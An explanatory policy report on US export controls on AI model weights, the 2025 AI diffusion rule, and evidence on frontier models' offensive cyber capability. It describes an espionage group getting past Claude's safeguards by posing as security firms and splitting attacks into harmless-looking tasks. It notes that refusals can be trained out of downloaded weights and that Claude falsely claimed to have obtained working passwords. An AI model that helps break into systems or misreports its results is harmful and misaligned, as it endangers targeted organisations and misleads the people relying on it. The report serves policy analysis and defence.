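# Export controls on frontier AI model weights as a limit on offensive cyber capability

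## What are model weights, and how does an export control work?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people without a government's permission. Many states apply such rules to dual-use items, such as encryption software or advanced computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

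In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI diffusion rule, extended these controls for the first time to the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. One reason BIS gave was a US intelligence assessment that AI could support offensive cyber operations, meaning breaking into other people's computer systems. BIS never enforced the weight control and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export law against two models already in service, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the US developer Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts the episode. It is hard to say whether such controls can hold back offensive cyber capability, partly because other developers publish capable weights for anyone to download.

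### Weights, code and access

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. Before training, the program's output is close to meaningless. Developers then train it on large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts.

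The code around the weights is much less scarce. BIS pointed out that developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and that a competitor can reverse-engineer the rest more easily than it could train new weights. A thief who takes the weights therefore has nearly everything and avoids the expensive training that someone with only the code would still have to do.

A developer can let others use its model while keeping the weights, or it can give the weights away. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. Customers send text to the model and get text back through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, bar a customer or shut the service down. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights as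 a file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer seeing how it is used, and can train it further, including training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is an open-weight model released in July 2024 with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard disk and takes about eleven minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit connection. Training the model took Meta roughly 31 million processor-hours. A copy of the file is identical to the original and runs without contacting Meta, so Meta cannot switch it off. Meta can take down its own download page, but this does not affect copies on other people's disks.

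BIS drew the same contrast between weights and chips. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in third countries, but physical goods take time to move. Stolen weights, BIS wrote, "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously."

Anyone who has the weights still needs a machine to run them on. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs more memory than a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has, though a version compressed to one byte per weight fits. Such a server is a real expense for a hobbyist but a trivial one for a state or a well-funded criminal group.

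### Training compute

Regulators who want to single out the most advanced models need something to measure. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For models of the current type the standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut training text. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four.

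Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs for the 405B model, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

Meta's own figure is also $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The AI diffusion rule drew its line at $10^{26}$ operations, about 2.6 times higher.

The estimate is rough. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, and it covers only the main training run unless someone adds the tokens from later stages. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those $N$ must count only the active parameters. A more basic limitation is that compute measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do.

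### The steps of a license decision

US export law sets a fixed sequence of steps for deciding whether an item needs a license. BIS's *Part 732*, the EAR's guide for exporters, lists all 29 steps, and Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces the official one-page version. An advanced AI chip is a useful example because BIS has controlled such chips since 2022 and the control on model weights followed the same steps.

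An exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR." Under BIS's *Part 734*, this covers nearly everything located in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for destinations such as Iran or North Korea. A US-designed AI chip easily falls within this scope. BIS has jurisdiction over any item subject to the EAR, but not every such item needs a license.

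BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). The entry for the most powerful AI chips, 3A090.a, covers chips with a "total processing performance" (arithmetic speed adjusted for precision) of 4,800 or more, as well as somewhat slower chips with high performance for their size. The entry BIS created for weights, 4E091, classed them as technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99. Exporters classify their own products and are responsible for mistakes, but they have a right to ask BIS for a ruling.

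The exporter then checks the destination. Each ECCN lists reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a Country Chart shows which reasons apply to which country. An "X" where the two meet means the export needs a license. Some entries name their destinations directly instead of using the chart. The list for advanced AI chips grew in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement now covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as three groups of countries, one of which consists of states under a US arms embargo, including China.

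Even when the destination raises no concern, the end user or the end use alone can trigger a license requirement, generally even for an EAR99 item. A company under a denial order cannot receive anything subject to the EAR without specific authorization, which BIS describes as "rarely granted." National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes one of the newest end-use rules, which requires a license when the exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or other listed places. That is the combined performance of 2,500 chips that just meet the 4,800 threshold.

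An exporter's obligations depend partly on what it "knows", so much of the system relies on what private companies notice about their customers. BIS tells exporters to look into "red flags", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business, and not to shield themselves from information. Without a red flag, they may generally take the customer's word.

If a license requirement applies, the exporter looks for a license exception, a standing permission to export without an application if stated conditions are met. Exceptions can depend on the item, the country, the end user and the end use. An exporter who qualifies for several may use the broadest, but no exception overrides a denial order. The AI diffusion rule included an exception for advanced chips that let companies based in 18 partner destinations, including Japan and Germany, receive the chips after certifying that they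 would not pass them on or rent them out in certain ways.

If no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license, and the outcome depends on the review policy. An application will probably be refused under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review means that officials weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still had to apply, but they had a much better chance of approval. The strictness of a control therefore depends on the review policy as well as the list of controlled items.

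### Four legal tools

Several features of the EAR matter more for AI than for ordinary freight.

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a document or explaining a process aloud can count as a release.

The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad. A foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of that technology or software. While the weight control was in the regulations, BIS had a version of this rule for weights that developers abroad produced with controlled chips.

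An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company by notifying it, without publishing a rule. For foreign-made items, BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic also went to a single company.

The EAR generally does not cover published material. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on an open website. Some encryption software, and computer files that let a machine produce a gun, remain subject to the EAR even after publication.

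### Alone, in a regime, or with a few allies

A unilateral control is one that a single state imposes. It is the quickest kind to write, but its persistent weakness is foreign availability. If the buyer can get a comparable item from another country, the exporter loses a sale and the control achieves little else. The foreign direct product rule helps only where the foreign supplier depends on US technology.

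States can also agree on a common list of controlled items. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is the main body for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members adopt control lists by consensus, and each then writes the entries into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. A common list closes off many alternative suppliers, but any member, including Russia, can block a new entry, and China is not a member.

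Coordination among a few allies falls between the two, and the best-known case is the controls on chip-making machines. Japan added advanced lithography equipment to its national control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands followed in September 2024, according to a footnote in BIS's rules. The footnote is part of a provision that gives allies some incentive to adopt the control. For certain machines that will make advanced chips, BIS sets the threshold for US content at zero, so a single controlled American part brings a foreign machine under US law unless the country exporting it already controls it. An ally that adopts the control therefore keeps the licensing decision. This approach requires only the states that make the item to take part, so it works well when there are only three.

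### Where is the border?

Everything above assumes that a controlled item moves from one place to another. Chips do, and so do weight files when someone sends them to a server in another country.

When a model is hosted, its weights stay in a data center in, say, Virginia, while a user in another country sends a question and receives an answer. Reddie describes this user as gaining access to a capability rather than possession of the technology. BIS long took a similar view of cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that renting out computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Consistent with that view, the AI diffusion rule controlled where weights could be stored but put no new restriction on use through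 apps and APIs.

Reddie reports that it is disputed whether the deemed-export rule could fill the gap. This seems doubtful on the wording of the EAR, since a release has to reveal technology or source code to the foreign person, and a chatbot's answer does not ordinarily reveal its weights. In November 2026 BIS did extend its chip controls to remote use, with the stated aim of "further aligning" them with the controls on physical shipment (BIS, 2026). That rule covers rented computing power, though, not access to a particular model. WilmerHale adds that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it believed it needed one.

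Once a model's weights are on a public website, people in every country can download them within hours without asking anyone, and the EAR excludes published material anyway. So an export control clearly applies only when closed weights physically move. Most foreign users of the strongest closed models never receive the weights.

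## Why is offensive cyber capability given as a reason to control weights?

The intelligence assessment that BIS cited in the AI diffusion rule listed four dangers: cyber attack, advanced military and intelligence applications, help for non-experts in developing weapons of mass destruction, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The example BIS spelled out was about chemical and biological weapons. BIS mentioned cyber again when it explained why it wanted to cover foreign-made weights, saying that direct access to weights might let malicious actors "develop AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks."

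In January 2025 this was a forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises. By December 2026 there was much more offensive cyber capability to measure.

The argument from cyber risk to a control on weights has four premises. BIS did not number them, but its reasoning relies on each:

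1. Frontier models add materially to what an attacker can do.
2. Holding the weights gives an attacker more than using the model through a service, because the holder can remove safeguards and escape monitoring.
3. The people who would misuse the weights have no equal substitute.
4. A license requirement keeps the weights from those people.

The control needs all four. Almost all the published evidence is about premise 1.

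### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practicing attacks. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

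A month later AISI had a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial systems that had defeated the earlier version, in 3 of 10. These results are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also estimates a trend. For this AISI uses a separate set of self-contained hacking tasks. It works out how long each would take a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. If the length starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months it is

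$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time $T$ at 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, while 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9.

Dropping any single model moves the 4.7 estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0. The larger problem is that AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI deliberately set a low cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend.

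Both of AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, which made them easier to attack. Models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI spent five months building the next, harder range, Zero Energy. It simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The model started without a login and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled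 form of the password) for the research part.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

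Zero Energy still had no security team to watch the network or respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal and skip the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

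AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though premise 1 is about what a model adds for an attacker. A tool that does an expert's work for $168 is a big change for someone who has no expert, while an intelligence agency with hundreds of experts gains mostly speed and volume.

### Attacks on real software and real organizations

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. In early August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it made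 Astra the first model to receive the designation.

OpenAI's evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, all in V8, the component that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

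The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This fits poorly with a designation whose conditions both mention hardened systems. Part of the difference may come from what each tester counted as hardened. Irregular ran its browser test with a key protection, the sandbox, turned off, while OpenAI says that Astra's attack escaped the sandbox.

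On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, so evasion hardly improved while nearly every other skill improved. These scores deserve more attention than they have had, because attackers need evasion when someone is watching the network, a condition that AISI's ranges leave out.

The best-documented real case dates from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target,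 finding a flaw, writing an attack and breaking in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Claude also falsely claimed to have obtained working passwords and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The attack tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own model and could not compare the campaign with what the same group would have done without AI.

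ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. One target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. The government has not named the attackers or the AI tools involved, so it is not publicly known whether they used a closed model. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said of the recent attacks in general that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

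Premise 1 is well supported, but it covers two different capabilities. Models greatly reduce the effort needed for familiar attacks on badly defended organizations. The strongest models can also find new flaws and devise new attacks, at least when no human defender intervenes. Controls on frontier weights could do much more to limit the second capability, because familiar attacks may not need a frontier model.

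### What do the weights add to an account?

A company that runs a closed model can limit what customers do with it. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that flag suspicious activity) and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone running the weights on their own servers would face only the trained refusals, and could remove those with further training. BIS warned that a terrorist group in that position might have "permanent access to the full range of capabilities."

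AISI tested both Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results are therefore a better guide to what someone with the weights could do than to what a paying customer could do.

The GTG-1002 case is evidence both for and against controlling weights. The group never had Claude's weights. Its operators opened accounts, said they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. No control on weights would have stopped them. But Anthropic eventually noticed the volume of activity, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. If the group had been running the model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have seen the activity or cut off access.

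Premise 2 is therefore true, but how much it matters depends on the service provider's safeguards. BIS did not restrict access to the service, so its control could prevent only the additional harm that comes from having the weights instead of an account. The weight control achieves little when safeguards are weak, because an attacker can sign up instead, and it protects more as they improve.

### Substitutes and licenses

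Capability tests on closed models cannot settle premises 3 and 4.

BIS accounted for substitutes by leaving models below its compute threshold uncontrolled, because their weights were already stored around the world and comparable models were available from foreign sources. It also assumed that rivals could not train their own frontier models without thousands of advanced chips. The premise that rivals lack substitutes looks weaker now, since AISI has found leading open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. At best, it holds for a limited time after each new closed model appears. The value of that time depends on what open-weight models can do and on what defenders do in the meantime.

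Premise 4 has a different weakness. A license requirement restricts companies that would otherwise send their weights abroad legally, and BIS believed that developers already kept their most advanced weights closely held. No US developer was proposing to send them to a hostile intelligence service, and thieves would ignore the requirement. It could make developers store weights more securely in their foreign data centers, but that benefit is narrower than the premise suggests.

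### The same skill helps defenders

Finding a flaw is also the first step in fixing it. OpenAI and Irregular both said they were reporting the zero-days Astra found to the makers of the affected products, and Anthropic used Claude to analyze the data from GTG-1002. Controls that keep a model from foreign attackers can also keep it from foreign hospitals and banks. BIS accepted a version of this objection for open-weight models, counting research into defenses against cyberattacks among the benefits of leaving their weights uncontrolled.

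The usual reply is that defenders can get access first. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It then released the model broadly as a service with added protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). BIS similarly reasoned that spreading weights in stages would give developers time to understand each generation's risks and build protections before the next stage.

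This reply works well for weights in particular. A foreign hospital can use a model through an API to check its software without holding the weights, so a control that leaves the API open hardly affects the hospital. The control does more harm to organizations that cannot send their code to an American company's servers, such as a defense ministry with a classified network. Even approved users face some limits, since OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first.

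A head start also helps only defenders who can use it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports NCSC figures showing that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A model that is better at finding software flaws does little to stop an attacker who has a stolen password. Browser makers can send a fix to most of their users within days, so a few months of early access could help them a lot. Power and water companies run older systems that are hard to patch, and they may still be exposed when attackers get a comparable model.

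## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule do to model weights?

The AI diffusion rule put model weights on the Commerce Control List through one new entry, ECCN 4E091. Its heading covers the "parameters" of any AI model that took $10^{26}$ or more "operations" to train. The control's scope depended on the notes under that heading, which some law firms misreported in their summaries. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before a change of president, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

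### What counted as training

BIS defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training. Operations were the arithmetic of the main training run and all later training, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset). Collecting and preparing the data did not count. BIS's worked example, for a very simple network, gives the standard estimate of $6 \times N \times D$.

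Developers often train a new model partly on text generated by an older one. Without a rule for this, a company could use most of its computing power on one model, train a second on that model's output, and count only the second run. BIS therefore required that if more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer add the operations used to produce that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

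Suppose a developer spends $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations on a new model, and a fifth of that run uses text from the developer's own unpublished model. The older model took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and $10^{24}$ to write the text. The count is

$$(6 + 8 + 0.1) \times 10^{25} = 1.41 \times 10^{26}$$

and ECCN 4E091 covers the new model. If the text had come from an open-weight model instead, the count would be $6.1 \times 10^{25}$, well under the line.

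The same test applied to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. A company that trained its model on answers from someone else's closed model would have had to count that model's training compute as well. It might have been unable to find that figure, because the other developer did not have to publish it.

### How an open release moved the threshold

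ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. BIS judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers kept better training methods secret. It also saw benefits in open weights, which small companies had used, for example, to build many of the leading translation applications, and which governments could examine for risks. BIS said this judgment held "for now" and that it would keep watching.

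To give a controlled model directly to a company in Brazil, a developer needed a license that BIS would probably refuse. Under the exclusion, the developer could instead post the same weights on a public website without a license, and the company could download them there. The control therefore relied on developers wanting to keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons.

BIS also saw no point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than a free one, since nobody would bother to steal it. It wrote this idea into the entry as a second threshold, which this formula calls $F$. $F$ is the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published training methods, to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. "Capable" here refers to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If a closed model took $C$ operations, and its developer did not build it on a published model,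 ECCN 4E091 covered it when

$$C \geq \max(10^{26},\ F)$$

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with open-weight releases. It treats $F$ as the compute that the open model's developer used, which is a natural reading but doesn't match the entry. $F$ is lower than that total if the developer wasted compute, and higher if the developer used efficient methods that it never published.

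For example, suppose a closed model was trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations when the best open-weight model had used $4 \times 10^{25}$. If the open model's developer used roughly the best published methods, $F$ is also about $4 \times 10^{25}$. Because $F$ is below the fixed threshold of $10^{26}$, the fixed threshold applies and the closed model needs a license.

Then a different company, in any country, publishes the weights of a better model that took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If this company also used the best published methods, $F$ rises to $2 \times 10^{26}$, which raises the threshold for the whole industry. The closed model is no longer controlled, although nothing about it has changed, and neither is any other closed model between $10^{26}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$.

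This outcome depends on how efficiently the open developer used compute. If it used at least a third more than the best published methods would have needed, $F$ is no higher than $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ and the closed model stays subject to export controls. The rule gave no figure for $F$ and did not name the benchmarks, so someone would have had to estimate it. Exporters could classify their own models using BIS's published guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling.

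A company might also download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry left such a model uncontrolled as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance of

$$A = \max(2.5 \times 10^{25},\ 0.25 \times F)$$

If $F$ is $2 \times 10^{26}$, the allowance is $5 \times 10^{25}$. A company that adds $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to the published $2 \times 10^{26}$ model may export the result without a license, even though its total of $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ is above both thresholds. If the company adds $6 \times 10^{25}$, it exceeds the allowance and needs a license.

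Sources give different numbers for this allowance. The control list entry, which is the binding text, sets it at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25 percent. These numbers are consistent with each other, since a quarter of $10^{26}$ is $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports them correctly, but a summary on Mondaq (2025) gives $10^{25}$ or 10 percent, and BIS's own preamble gives $2 \times 10^{25}$ or 25 percent.

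The allowance of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations was more than Llama 3.1 405B's entire training run used, and probably far more than a company would need to specialize a strong published model in a field such as hacking.

BIS said the moving threshold excluded closed models "less powerful" than the best open model, but the entry compared training compute. BIS had also written that closed developers get more capability out of the same compute. Publication of an open model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations could therefore remove controls from a closed model that was trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ but was more capable and still well worth stealing.

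The other weakness is that $F$ could only rise. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that $F$ should not fall when training methods improve. Suppose $F$ is $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and new methods then double the capability developers get from each operation. A new closed model trained with $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations would be about as capable as an older one trained with $3.8 \times 10^{26}$, but it would still be uncontrolled.

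### Which models met the threshold in January 2025?

BIS wrote that it knew of no open-weight model above $10^{26}$ operations, but it made no such statement about closed models. It called models at $10^{26}$ "the next generation", which suggests that it expected few or none to be on the market. Mondaq goes further than BIS's statement when it reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the control's criteria. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time and concluded that the weight control would not affect existing models.

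That gap would not have lasted long. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing their compute "by several multiples each year." If compute tripled each year, it would double in less than eight months. BIS designed the control for models that companies were about to train. Whether training compute is a good way to identify the models that matter for hacking is a separate question.

### Who could receive the weights?

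The rule required a license to export model weights controlled under ECCN 4E091 to any destination, including close allies. Published accounts differ on how BIS would treat applications for allied countries. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), BIS would apply a presumption of denial to every application. BIS wrote the same in one passage of the rule's preamble, but on the next page it promised a presumption of approval for the 18 partner destinations.

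The regulation, available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied a presumption of denial to end users if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered outside the listed destinations. Those destinations were the United States and its 18 partners, so a British or Japanese company did not face the presumption.

Most such companies would not have needed to apply, because of License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only license exception open to controlled weights. It let companies headquartered in a listed destination receive weights anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security conditions. The table shows how these provisions would have applied to a US developer that wanted to send controlled weights abroad.

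| Recipient | Location of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data center | Japan | No license needed if storage is secure |
| The developer's own data center | Brazil | No license needed if storage is secure |
| Brazilian cloud company | Brazil | License needed, presumption of denial |
| French subsidiary of a Brazilian company | France | License needed, presumption of denial |
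| Chinese subsidiary of a German company | China | License needed, no presumption in the regulation |

The last row shows a gap in the drafting. Under the preamble, a presumption of denial would apply to any destination off the list, including China, but under the regulation only the location of the company's headquarters matters.

The list was short and left out Poland, India and Israel, among many others. Companies from those countries faced the same presumption of denial as Chinese ones. For advanced chips, by contrast, BIS set quotas for most of the world and refused nearly all exports to China. It was stricter with weights because, unlike chips, they can be copied.

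A license requirement for technology normally covers deemed exports, and many AI researchers at US companies are foreign citizens, so the rule could have been very disruptive. But BIS exempted the permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters in a listed destination. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer could work with the weights without a license, but a visiting researcher employed by a Chinese university would have needed one.

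### Weights that foreign companies trained

A control on American weights alone would have given foreign developers an advantage, so BIS added a foreign direct product rule for weights at section 734.9(l) of the EAR. The rule brought foreign weights under US jurisdiction if they met the definition in ECCN 4E091 and were trained on chips or computers that were subject to the EAR and listed among BIS's advanced computing items.

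The AI diffusion rule brought model weights trained abroad under US jurisdiction in two steps. Foreign factories make many advanced AI chips with US technology, and a foreign direct product rule already made such chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for certain destinations. The AI diffusion rule first extended that coverage to all destinations. Weights that a company trained on those chips in a foreign data center then became subject to the EAR too. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled machines, or compressing it by storing each weight with fewer digits, did not remove it from US jurisdiction.

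Suppose a French company trains a closed model in Paris with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, using controlled chips, while $F$ is still below that number. It could give the weights to a German company under License Exception AIA if the storage was secure, and it could publish them without a license. But it would need a US license to give them to a Polish company, and the US would probably refuse, even though both countries are in the European Union.

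The rule would have been much harder to apply to the developers that most worried BIS. A Chinese company that trained a closed model on smuggled American chips would have broken US law each time it transferred the weights to another Chinese company, but the United States would have had few practical ways to detect or stop the transfers. If the company had used chips made without US technology, the rule would not have applied.

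The weight control depended on the chip controls, because rivals that could buy enough advanced chips could train frontier weights themselves. BIS therefore had to limit chips as well. For countries that were neither listed destinations nor embargoed, it set a quota for 2025 to 2027 that Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end processors per country. Vetted companies could have more. BIS set their limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

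Developers could have avoided these limits by renting computing power, so companies that received chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent it to anyone from outside the listed destinations for training a model covered by ECCN 4E091. BIS also warned US cloud providers that training such a model for the US subsidiary of a company from outside those destinations was a red flag, because the subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and either apply for a license or tell the customer to do so.

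### How the weights had to be stored

The security conditions attached to License Exception AIA are the part of the rule most directly related to theft. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet them.

The facility had to meet the standards behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS banned windows in the server areas and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet staff with access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and run a program to detect insider threats.

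The company also had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. It had to work out how fast each connection with direct or indirect access to the weights needed to send data for its proper purpose, and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API secured against extraction.

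A file the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 gigabytes, gives a sense of the scale. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the cutoff is

$$\frac{8.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}} \approx 51{,}000 \text{ bytes per second}$$

That is about 13,000 tokens of text per second, which a service with thousands of simultaneous users would easily exceed. Ordinary customer access would therefore have had to go through the narrow API. Limiting a connection to 51 kilobytes per second increases the time a thief with a foothold in the data center needs to copy the weights from eleven minutes to half a year, and makes the theft much more likely to be noticed.

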